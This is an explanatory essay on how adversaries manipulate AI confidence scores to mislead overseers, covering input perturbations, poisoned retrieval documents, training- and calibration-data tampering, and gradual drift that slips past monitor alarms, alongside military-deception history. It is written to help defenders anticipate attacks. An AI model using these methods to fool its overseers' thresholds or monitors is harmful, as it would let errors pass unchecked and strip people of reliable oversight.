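# How adversaries manipulate the confidence signals of AI systems, and how overseers can defend them

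## What confidence signals tell an overseer, and what an opponent gains by moving them

A confidence signal is any output that an overseer can use to judge how likely an AI system is to be right. It can be a score, a spread of answers, a percentage stated in words, a set of possible answers or a refusal to answer. The overseer is the person or program that decides whether to act on the system's output, check it or reject it. Few overseers can check everything, so most accept high-confidence outputs and send low-confidence ones to a human or another system, which is called deferral. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) says that calibrated confidence lets downstream systems decide when to trust a model and when to fall back on something else.

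Companies have recently begun selling the confidence signal as a product. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI unveiled Jev, a "decision model" that returns numbers instead of text. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the three kinds of question it takes: a statement to judge true or false, a choice among options, and a rating on a scale. OpenAI followed with a Decisions API, and Willison (2026), in *Release*, found its design very similar. Software that calls such a model can act on the number without human review.

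An opponent who can influence the system's inputs can therefore do harm by changing its reported confidence. Raising it above what the evidence warrants creates false confidence, which lets errors through. If the opponent lowers it instead, the resulting false doubt causes good outputs to be discarded and gives reviewers more cases than they can handle. The amount of harm depends on what the confidence score measures and what rule the overseer applies to it.

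### What each signal measures

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes by computing a raw score, z, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1 by giving class j the probability exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes. The largest probability is the usual confidence signal. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses it as a baseline because it is simple and often hard to beat. This signal measures how far one class's score exceeds the others. It can't show that the right answer is missing from the list, because the probabilities sum to 1 over the listed classes regardless.

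The counterpart in language models is token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words or word fragments it produced. This number mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that token probability cannot always capture whether the meaning is reliable, and that companies selling access to a model may not provide it.

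Disagreement among several models is a different kind of evidence. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points and measure the variance of their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it uses a single network, run many times with random parts switched off. Both methods mainly measure what *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is correct. It arises, for example, when the training data do not represent the task. How evenly the average prediction spreads over the classes is a better measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the paper's term for noise in the task itself. Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors, because networks trained on the same flawed data can make the same mistake.

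An overseer can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, so it may not reflect how likely the answer is to be correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Greater size and further training do not clearly fix this. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, cites evidence that modern models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse.

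An overseer can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking the same question several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and taking the share in the largest group. This share measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that has learned a common misconception can score high by repeating it every time.

Real systems blend these signals, which can hide a shared weakness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes a token-probability signal from the model's own confidence rating. It averages the confidence levels that correspond to the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability that the model would write each digit, so even odds between "9" (0.95) and "5" (0.55) give 0.75. Its agreement signal averages the ratings stated in the attempts that reached the majority answer, out of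 four attempts by default. Both signals are built from the stated rating, so an opponent who moves the rating moves all three numbers, and an overseer can't treat them as independent evidence.

### Calibration and ranking quality

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is perfectly calibrated, a fraction t of the answers it gives at confidence t are correct, for every t between 0 and 1. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right. Its confidence is 30 percentage points too high, so an overseer who trusts it will expect 10 errors and get 40.

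Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps. The tester sorts the answers into bins by reported confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and weights each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If we add another 300 answers at 70% confidence to the 100 above, and 204 of the new answers (68%) are right, the ECE is ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 2 = 9 points. That looks tolerable, but the overseer would probably act on the bin that is 30 points off. The absolute value also discards the direction of the error, so a system 30 points too confident gets the same score as one 30 points too hesitant, and anyone looking for an opponent's manipulation needs to know which way the system is off.

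A system with a low ECE on one set of inputs may not have a low ECE on another, and an opponent can change the inputs. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four current decision models on 1,440 small browser tasks whose answers followed from records on the page. Mean ECE was 2.6% on clean pages and rose to about 36% when the researchers added one misleading comment to the page without changing the records.

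Ranking quality is separate from calibration. It is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their values. A system that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and an ECE of zero, but an overseer can't use its scores to find the three answers in ten that need checking. Another system might report 51% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one. If it is usually right, its calibration is poor, but an overseer can catch every error by checking the answers that score below a cut-off between the two numbers.

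The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5, and so does the system that always gives 70% confidence. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

The difference also matters for repairs. Many calibration methods rescale the scores without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot show that, at any given acceptance rate, the overseer then accepts the same cases as before. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. It can reorder cases slightly, but in their tests on images it improved ECE while barely changing the ranking. So if an opponent has scrambled the order of the cases, adjusting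 the scores afterwards will make the averages look better but leave the overseer checking the wrong answers.

### Where the overseer draws the line

The overseer's problem has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and r the cost of a review. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Deferring costs r. Deferral is cheaper when (1 − p)L > r, which rearranges to

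p < 1 − r/L.

With L = 50 and r = 1, the overseer should act only when confidence is above 98%. This is a version of Chow's rule from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of rejection set to c, so c = r/L.

The derivation assumes that reviewers never err. If they let a wrong action through in a fraction e of cases, deferral costs r + eL and the cut-off drops to 1 − e − r/L. An error rate of one in a hundred lowers it to 97%. The derivation also assumes that p is the true probability. The overseer has only the reported confidence, so a cut-off computed from costs is only as good as the calibration. The confidence must also rank cases. The always-70% system doesn't, so no cut-off makes it selective. It sends every case to review at L = 50 and none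 at L = 3.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on which side of the line the probability falls, not on its exact value. With c = 0.2 the line is at 80%, so a case at 88% gets the same treatment as a case at 96%. The researchers use this fact to build better classifiers. An opponent can use it too, because they only need to move a case across the line and don't have to control the number precisely.

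An opponent can do more damage by raising confidence than by lowering it. If an answer has a true 60% chance of being right, acting on it carries an expected loss of 20, compared with 1 for a review, so pushing it over the 98% line loses the overseer 19. If an answer has a true 99.5% chance of being right, acting on it carries an expected loss of only 0.25, so pushing it into review wastes 0.75. In these examples, false confidence does about 25 times as much damage per answer.

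False doubt makes up for this because an opponent can create it in many cases, especially when the cut-off is strict. If the cut-off is 98%, a case at 99% needs to lose only a little over one point to fall below it, whereas a case at 60% has to gain 38 points to reach it. Suppose an overseer handles 10,000 cases a day and has staff for 500 reviews. An opponent who pushes a tenth of the cases below the cut-off creates 1,000 reviews. The overseer must then leave cases undecided or lower the cut-off, which lets through errors in cases the opponent never touched.

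There is some evidence that false doubt is harder to induce than false confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of networks that classify the nodes of a graph, found that attacks could raise confidence almost to 1, while attacks meant to lower it often fell well short of their target, which was to spread confidence evenly over all the classes. But an opponent needs a much smaller drop than that when the threshold is 98%.

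### Two aims, and why the answer can stay the same

Ledda and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by their effect on the system's reported uncertainty. An overconfidence attack lowers it and undermines integrity, the property that what passes the check deserves to pass. An underconfidence attack raises it and undermines availability, because users disregard a system that still works. Writers on military deception make a related distinction between M-type deception, which makes the target certain of something false, and A-type deception, which makes the target less certain by adding plausible alternatives. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) adds a maximum miscalibration attack, which combines the two effects by raising confidence on wrong answers and lowering it on right ones, and a random confidence attack, which leaves scores that look reasonable but carry little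 information.

Ledda and colleagues give two examples of these aims. In the first, an AI system outlines tumours on medical scans and reports its uncertainty about each outline, and the doctor spends more time on the uncertain ones. An opponent who raises the reported uncertainty gives the doctor unnecessary work. In the second, a system counts people in surveillance video for police monitoring a crowd, and gives a 95% confidence interval with each count. Bad light or extreme weather can make it undercount. Normally the interval would then widen and the police would disregard the count. If an opponent keeps the interval narrow, the police believe the low count, which raises the risk of casualties.

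In both cases, the opponent leaves the outline or the count unchanged. This is possible because an answer and its confidence are different quantities, even when one network produces both. A classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, whether that probability is 99% or 40%. Ledda and colleagues write the attack as a search for a small change to the input that makes the uncertainty as low or as high as possible, without reference to the correct answer. Obadinma and colleagues also require the predicted label to stay the same.

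An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer when the answer is a whole sentence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered images so that models answering questions about them produced exactly the same text, but with lower confidence in right answers and higher confidence in wrong ones.

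An opponent has practical reasons to change only the confidence signal and not the answer. Anyone who monitors accuracy will see nothing unusual, because the answers stay the same. All AI systems make some mistakes on their own, so an opponent who wants errors to get past an overseer can wait for them and suppress the warning. Targeting confidence alone can also be easier. In experiments by Ledda and colleagues, attacks that targeted only uncertainty manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also tried to cause a wrong answer.

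An opponent can make wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones without knowing which are which. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested an attack that used the model's own confidence as a guess at which answers were right, lowering high scores and raising low ones. For the two confidence measures on which they could run this test fairly, the attack brought AUROC below 0.5 in all twelve combinations of model and question set. They also simulated an overseer who accepts answers above a fixed cut-off. When they aimed the attack at that cut-off, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set in all twelve combinations, so the overseer would have done better to ignore confidence. The attack requires an opponent who controls the image and can compute how each pixel affects the score, which is realistic for openly released models and much less so for a model behind a company's servers.

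### What an opponent may control

Researchers have most often studied opponents who control the input. Tests set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make to an input. Khanmohammadi and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can notice on a minority of images if they look closely. The opponent's knowledge of the model matters as much as the budget. Some opponents can read the model's internal workings, some can only submit inputs and see the resulting scores, and some see only the final decision.

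Many language systems look up documents before they answer, so an opponent can steer an answer without changing the user's question by planting a text where the system will read it. Such a text is called a poisoned document. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) fed false passages to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and rated by hand how assertive their answers sounded, from 0 to 2. Among questions the models could answer correctly unaided, wrong answers given after reading only false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers given after reading sound ones. This evidence is limited to 100 questions and to ratings of tone.

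*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) asked a model to rate its own answers about building rules from 1 to 5. With clean documents, 91.4% of the answers rated 5 were right, compared with 61.6% with poisoned documents. The model gave fewer top ratings after the poisoning, 75% of answers instead of 95%, but its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.489).

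An opponent with access to training data can manipulate a system's confidence before the system goes into use. Obadinma and colleagues describe earlier work by Zeng and others in which planted training examples make the system highly confident on and near chosen inputs of a kind it was never meant to handle. The original labels are unchanged, so a check for mislabelled examples would not find the problem.

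Calibration data, the held-out cases the overseer uses to set the cut-off or rescale the scores, are a smaller target, but tampering with them has a wider effect. Suppose the overseer requires 98% accuracy, but only 90 of the 100 held-out cases scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 are right. An opponent slips in 400 easy cases that score in the same band, all of which the system gets right, and raises the record to 490 out of 500, exactly 98%. The overseer then lowers the cut-off to 0.90. Without any further tampering, every genuine case in the band now passes unchecked, even though about one in ten is wrong.

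Finally, the opponent may own the system. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an opponent can use confidence to hide errors or deny service while accuracy stays high. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a dishonest lender that trains its model to report low confidence on a group of applicants it wants to refuse. The model then abstains on them, so each refusal looks like caution. Within that group, the model is right far more often than its reported confidence implies, and the overseer, here a regulator or auditor, can measure that gap.

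## Working out which false belief an opponent will encourage

An overseer who knows which inputs an opponent can alter still has to guess what the opponent will use them for. Experiments on AI systems give little help, because the researcher picks the attacker's aim in advance. Real opponents in military history chose their own aims, and scholars have drawn rules from their choices about which false beliefs a deceiver prefers.

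*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. On this definition, the deceiver wants the target to believe something and to act on that belief in a way that benefits the deceiver. A defender can work backwards through these goals, starting with what the overseer might do that would benefit an opponent, such as releasing a bad output or spending the day's reviews on good ones. The defender then asks which beliefs would lead the overseer to do it, and which of those beliefs an opponent could produce most easily.

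### Certainty and confusion

M-type (misleading) deception creates false certainty. One example is Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. The Germans could not hide an army massing on the border, so they presented the build-up as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before attacking, and the Germans encouraged that belief. The historian Barton Whaley, whom Daniel and colleagues quote, wrote that this made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". The Federation of American Scientists' *Military deception* (2019) quotes nearly the same words from US Army doctrine, along with the advice that such deceptions often work on strong-minded commanders who accept more risk.

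A-type deception (A for ambiguity) leaves the target unsure. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used Plan Bodyguard to threaten invasions in Scandinavia, several parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some threats more believable than others, but they had to consider them, which helped keep troops in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed in France. The deceiver benefits because a confused target tends to wait for better information or spread its forces thinly.

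In practice the two types overlap, and Daniel and colleagues place the results of deception on a scale from complete conviction to complete confusion. They put the Germans just before the Normandy landings about three-quarters of the way towards conviction, since Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais but still kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. On this account, deceivers usually aim for conviction because it benefits them more, but they often produce confusion instead because a target who resists the story may be unable to dismiss it. An overseer who sees a burst of low confidence scores therefore shouldn't assume that the opponent wanted doubt, since the scores may result from a failed attempt to create false confidence.

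A target can also become confused without an opponent's help. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) recounts Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She separated signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that didn't. American analysts had the signals in December 1941, but they also had a good deal of evidence for every wrong interpretation, and those interpretations looked wrong only afterwards.

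In Wohlstetter's terms, A-type deception adds noise, while M-type deception makes the noise point in one direction, so the target doesn't notice any ambiguity. This difference should show up in some confidence signals. Suppose a language model is asked the same question several times. If an opponent has planted documents that contradict one another, the model's answers will tend to vary, and its measured confidence will fall. If the documents all support the same wrong answer, the model's answers will tend to agree, and its confidence will rise. A monitor that looks only for unusual disagreement would miss the second attack.

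### What each kind is worth to the attacker

A small game shows when an opponent should prefer one type to the other. An attacker can strike any one of n sites, and the defender can guard only one. The attack succeeds unless both choose the same site. If all the sites are equally credible and equally valuable, each side does best to choose at random, because the other could exploit any regular habit. The defender then guards the right site with probability 1/n, so the attacker succeeds with probability

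1 − 1/n.

If a defender guards one of n equally credible sites at random, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 50% with two sites and 90% with ten. A-type deception raises this rate by adding credible sites, but each new site adds less. The third site adds about 17 percentage points, and the tenth adds about one. M-type deception makes the defender certain of one wrong site, so the defender guards it and loses every time. The attacker's gain over random choice is then 1/n, or 50 percentage points with two sites and 10 with ten.

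A decoy can help the attacker even if the defender isn't certain it is the target. Suppose the defender guards the decoy with probability q and otherwise chooses evenly among the remaining n − 1 sites. An attacker who strikes one of those remaining sites succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)/(n − 1). With four sites and q at 75%, that is about 92%, compared with 75% if the defender had chosen evenly among all four.

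If the defender might see through the deception, the attacker can do worse by deceiving than by choosing a site at random. Suppose the defender sees through the story with probability b and works out the real site from it. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − b, so deception beats random choice among n sites only if b is less than 1/n. With ten sites, a 10% risk of exposure cancels the whole gain. Daniel and colleagues think that a deceiver is probably no worse off if the target ignores or dismisses the signals. But Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, warns that an exposed deception may be worse than none, because it could draw attention to the true plan. An opponent therefore has reason to look for a story that the target is unlikely to question.

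The game also describes an overseer who can inspect one of n document feeds a day while an opponent poisons one of them. Random inspection misses the poisoned feed with probability 1 − 1/n. If the overseer instead always inspects the feed whose answers have the lowest confidence, the poisoned feed will always escape an overseer whose opponent can create false doubt about a clean one. That doubt makes the overseer certain that the clean feed is the one to inspect.

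### Why deceivers build on existing beliefs

Magruder's principle is that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who held Yorktown in 1862 by parading a small force in front of an opponent who already overestimated Confederate numbers.

The Normandy landings are the best-known example. The Germans already thought that the Pas de Calais, across the narrowest part of the Channel, was the most likely place for an invasion. Under a plan called Fortitude South, the Allies simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and supported the story with agents' reports, rumours and bombing. They presented the Normandy landing as a preliminary to a larger one at Calais, so the Germans could still believe the story after the real invasion began. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the landings, waiting for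 an attack that the Allies never intended.

The target also has to think the belief could be true. In 1943 the Allies simulated a cross-Channel invasion, but the Germans barely reacted because they judged the forces in Britain too small for one. The following year the British had 35 to 40 divisions available and invented a force twice that size.

Part of Magruder's principle follows from Bayes' rule and would hold even for a perfectly rational target. Under that rule, the odds a person gives a claim after seeing new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the target will act at 98% confidence, or odds of 49 to 1. A target who is already 90% sure (9 to 1) needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 5.4, while one who gives the claim only a 10% chance (1 to 9) needs evidence that multiplies them by 441. If each false report triples the odds,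 the deceiver needs two reports in the first case and six in the second.

Heuer, who applied experimental psychology to intelligence analysis, argues that people are also biased in ways that make the difference larger. They form impressions quickly, often from unclear early evidence, and then interpret later evidence to fit them. When contrary reports arrive one at a time, none may be strong enough to change the analyst's mind, and nobody reviews them together. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for example, American analysts compared each day's reports with those of the day before. People also tend to be more confident in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body with some contradictions, so a deceiver benefits from keeping contradictory evidence from the target.

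People can keep a belief even after its source is discredited. During the Second World War, British intelligence secretly controlled some of Germany's agents and tried to make the Germans distrust one of them, so that they would trust the others more. The Germans kept trusting him however blatantly he behaved. But Heuer's evidence comes largely from laboratory experiments, and he acknowledges that it is hard to show that a particular bias was the main cause of any historical mistake.

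Sometimes a deceiver has no choice but to change a belief. After their victories in North Africa, the Allies wanted to invade Sicily in 1943, where the Germans expected them. The British dressed a corpse as a courier, planted false plans to attack Sardinia on it, and backed up the plans with other rumours and signs. Hitler read the intelligence report on the documents and changed his orders. This left the Germans dispersed and confused about where the attack would come, which is closer to the effect of an A-type deception.

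For the harder task of changing a belief, Heuer advises starting with evidence too strong to ignore and quickly following it with more. A defender is therefore more likely to see a sudden run of striking evidence from several directions when an opponent is trying to change a belief. An opponent who is reinforcing a belief can add small, unremarkable confirmations over a long time.

### How well the historical record supports the principle

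Whaley collected cases of strategic surprise and deception from 1914 to 1968. Heuer reports that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone attempted it, and that 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. In 1980 the CIA analysed a larger set of Whaley's cases, covering 232 engagements. Of the 131 deceptions in this set, 110 (84%) built on preconceptions. They produced surprise more often than the others did:

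| | Surprise | No surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Built on preconceptions | 106 | 4 |
| Did not | 17 | 4 |

The success rates are 96% and 81%. If the eight failures had fallen among the 131 deceptions at random, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02), so chance is a poor explanation of the table as it stands.

The result is fragile, though. Two more failures among the deceptions built on preconceptions would raise p to just above 0.05, and there are good reasons to suspect that some failures are missing from the data. For the tactical cases, researchers used the battles they had records of rather than a random sample, and a failed deception may leave no record if the target never noticed it and the deceiver never mentioned it. Historians also knew how each case ended, and when a deception has worked, it is easy to find a preconception that it seems to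 have exploited.

Estimates can depend heavily on which cases are chosen. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, took a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53% of operations, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. A similar sample could show whether the 84% figure for preconceptions would also fall.

The data better support a prediction about what deceivers choose than a claim about what works. Deceptions that contradicted the target's beliefs, or were unrelated to them, still achieved surprise about four times in five. A defender who protects only the beliefs an opponent could easily reinforce would therefore remain exposed to these other deceptions.

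### Deception or self-deception

When a deceiver reinforces something the target already believes, it is hard to tell how much the deceiver contributed. Daniel and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the target would have kept the belief anyway. Roger Hesketh, who took part in Fortitude and wrote its history, compared the problem to Aesop's fable of the fly that sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust the chariot raised.

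Historians disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the deceiver and how much to the victim. Whaley's account of 1941 gives German deception a large role. Yet the rumour of an ultimatum seems to have started on its own before Hitler used it, and Stalin threatened to silence an agent who correctly predicted the attack. Abraham Ben-Zvi, whose study Heuer discusses, examined five surprise attacks, including this one and Pearl Harbor. In every case, leaders discounted specific warnings because they conflicted with long-held assumptions. On that reading, the victims mostly deceived themselves. In Wohlstetter's explanation of Pearl Harbor, the noise was enough to hide the signals, even without a skilled deceiver or a stubborn victim.

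The same dispute has followed the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military released a summary of its own inquiry in February 2025. It had assumed that Hamas neither wanted a large-scale war nor was preparing for one, and it concluded in hindsight that Hamas had used deception that "reinforced this perception", according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* describes the central misconception as the belief that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that Israel also believed better living conditions in Gaza would reduce Hamas's motivation for war. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* adds that the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar thought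 success depended on total surprise.

This looks like a clear example of Magruder's principle, but the account comes from the Israeli military, which was itself surprised by Hamas and has not published its full report. Crediting Hamas with skilful deception can make the military's failure look more excusable, although the military also admits in its summary to a decades-long misunderstanding. Other accounts put more weight on Israel's own errors. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, blamed policies that propped up Hamas rule in exchange for calm, according to Michigan Public (2025). *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) compares the attack with the surprise of 1973 and stresses groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology.

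An independent inquiry might settle some of this, but Yonatan (2026) reports in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, Helm (2026) quotes government critics who warn that evidence is more likely to disappear the longer the country waits.

Predicting an opponent's aim may not require knowing whether Hamas's deception or Israel's self-deception was more to blame. On either account, Israel already held the belief, and someone who had listed its assumptions about Hamas would have known what a deception was likely to reinforce. The dispute matters more for defence. Better detection of false signals might have helped if Hamas's deception was decisive, but if self-deception was, Israel needed to re-examine the assumption, and catching individual lies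 would have achieved little.

Ukraine's 2022 offensives are a recent case with the same difficulty. That summer, Ukraine's leaders talked openly about an offensive at Kherson in the south, and Russia sent reinforcements there. In September, Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv in the north-east. Ukraine also attacked at Kherson, so most of the story was true. Deception planners recommend this, and one expert whom Daniel and colleagues cite thought a deception should be 80 to 90% true. Because the Kherson offensive was real, it is hard to say how far Ukraine misled Russia and how far Russia simply misjudged which attack would matter more.

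New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, lists commercial sensing and wider battlefield awareness among the developments changing military deception. If both sides can see most troop movements, deceivers will gain less from trying to hide them and more from giving them a familiar explanation, as the Germans did in 1941.

### Which beliefs are cheap to reinforce in an AI system

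Applying Magruder's principle to AI systems is an argument by analogy. A model's training gives it tendencies to find some answers likelier than others before it reads any new document, and these tendencies may work like preconceptions. The overseer has expectations too, about when the system is reliable and what an attack would look like. An opponent can try to exploit either set, so a defender should list both. Some plausible entries are:

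| Belief already in place | What an opponent could do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned a common misconception | Plant a document that repeats it | False confidence in a wrong answer |
| The overseer trusts the system on routine cases | Make a harmful case look routine | The error passes without review |
| The overseer takes agreement between documents as confirmation | Plant the same claim in several places | High confidence looks well supported |
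| The overseer expects poor results on bad scans | Slightly degrade good scans | False doubt looks natural |
| The overseer suspects tampering in one feed | Add clumsy signs of tampering to a true document | The overseer discards good evidence |

The last row comes from a problem Heuer describes. Analysts who are alert to deception are likely to dismiss evidence that conflicts with their views, and when a deception is succeeding, that evidence tends to be true. Whaley found ten cases in which an attacker's detailed plans reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five of the fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fabrications. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that suspicion is also a belief an opponent can exploit.

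To decide which false beliefs to guard against first, the defender can ask how much the opponent would gain from each, how close the model's confidence in it already is to the level at which the overseer acts, and whether the opponent controls a channel that can support it. The defender should also ask whether contrary evidence would reach the overseer by another route. A misconception belongs near the top of the list if the model already holds it with 90% confidence and reads unvetted web pages in that field, and nobody checks the answers.

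Attacks on graph classifiers raised confidence more easily than they lowered it. That finding concerns the general level of confidence, so it doesn't test this analogy, because Magruder's principle is about particular beliefs.

A direct test would use multiple-choice questions, so that the tester can read the probability the model gives each answer before it sees any documents. For each question, the tester picks one wrong answer that the model rates as fairly likely and another that it rates as very unlikely. The tester then writes false documents that are identical except for the answer they support, adds one, two or four of them to a true document, and records how many it takes to raise the model's confidence in each wrong answer above the overseer's cut-off.

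The likelier answer should need fewer documents to cross the cut-off. That alone would justify making the list, but it could happen simply because that answer starts closer to the cut-off. To find out whether the model also has a bias like the one Heuer describes in people, the tester should compare how much each document multiplies the odds of the answer it supports. A larger multiplier for answers the model already favoured would be evidence of such a bias. If unlikely answers needed just as few documents, the model's existing beliefs would not help predict an opponent's choice, and the defender should drop those beliefs from the list.

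The analogy is weakest for attacks that change individual pixels. An opponent who can calculate how each pixel affects the score doesn't need a plausible story and may be able to raise or lower the model's confidence regardless of what the model would otherwise have concluded. The overseer's expectations are then a better guide to the opponent's aim than the model's expectations are, because a person or program still has to accept the resulting score.

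## Working out when an opponent will use a signal that has earned trust

An opponent who has chosen a false belief to encourage still has to decide when to act. Overseers tend to trust a confidence signal's next high score if its earlier ones have usually been right. An opponent can exploit this through conditioning, which means repeating a harmless pattern until the overseer stops reacting to it. An opponent can also let the signal earn trust on ordinary cases and interfere only when a case is valuable enough.

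### Conditioning before an attack

In early 1942 Hitler wanted to bring three large warships, the Scharnhorst, the Gneisenau and the Prinz Eugen, home from Brest on France's Atlantic coast. He chose a route through the English Channel, within range of British coastal radar. Jamming could hide the ships, but a sudden burst of it would alert the British. According to Byford, in *‘Executive Fuller!’*, the Luftwaffe's director of communications, General Wolfgang Martini, therefore raised the jamming gradually over two weeks. By the time the ships sailed on the night of 11 February, the radar operators were used to interference. Some watch officers found it suspicious, but others dismissed them as "scaremongers".

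Accounts of Martini's jamming differ. The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a manual on battlefield deception, says the Germans jammed at the same time every day so that operators would blame the atmosphere. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes jamming that increased gradually over only three days. The difference matters to a defender because daily repetition makes interference familiar, while a slow increase keeps each day's change too small to notice.

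A slow increase can also defeat an automatic alarm. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when today's noise is more than 20 points above the average of the previous seven days. If the noise rises by 4.9 points a day, it never gets more than 19.6 points above that average, so it can climb almost 69 points in two weeks without triggering the alarm. A monitor that compared each day with a fixed level from before the jamming would raise the alarm on the fifth day. An overseer who keeps updating what counts as a normal confidence score has the same weakness as the first monitor. Comparing new scores with an old, trusted set helps, although it will also produce some false alarms when the cases change for innocent reasons.

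Jamming was only one reason the ships escaped, so nobody can say how much of the British failure came from conditioning. The British expected the ships to pass through the Channel at night, but the Germans went in daylight. The NSA's short history *The Channel Dash* adds that British codebreakers didn't read the German naval messages of 10 to 12 February until the 15th. Byford also blames excessive secrecy and a commander who took 200 of the 300 waiting bombers off the operation without telling the other services.

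One new radar near Dover was still tracking the ships clearly that morning, according to the RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022). The British first took its plots for air-sea rescue aircraft. Igoe, a fighter controller, came on duty later and saw that the plots were moving at 25 knots, far too slow for aircraft and too fast for a freighter convoy. He raised the alarm and sent two Spitfires to look. His check worked because it compared the plots' speed with what ships and aircraft can physically do, so it didn't matter how normal the interference had come to seem.

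Conditioning can also teach a target to react in a predictable way. Before attacking Peenemünde, Germany's rocket research site, in August 1943, the British regularly sent Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, along one route to bomb Berlin. On the night of the attack, eight Mosquitoes flew that route again, and 203 German fighters went to Berlin. Meanwhile, 597 bombers headed for Peenemünde, and the British lost 40 of them. The US Army manual cites a German post-war claim that the defenders might otherwise have shot down another 160. That would have brought the losses to a third of the force, but the claim can't be tested.

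Israel's experience in 1973 shows why the cost of reacting matters. That spring Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, so Israel went on alert and called up some reserves at considerable expense. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had judged war unlikely, and he gained credibility when no attack came. When Egypt massed its forces again in the autumn, he made the same judgment, and Israel ordered a general mobilisation only on the morning of the attack. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt staged the spring alarm or really meant to attack then.

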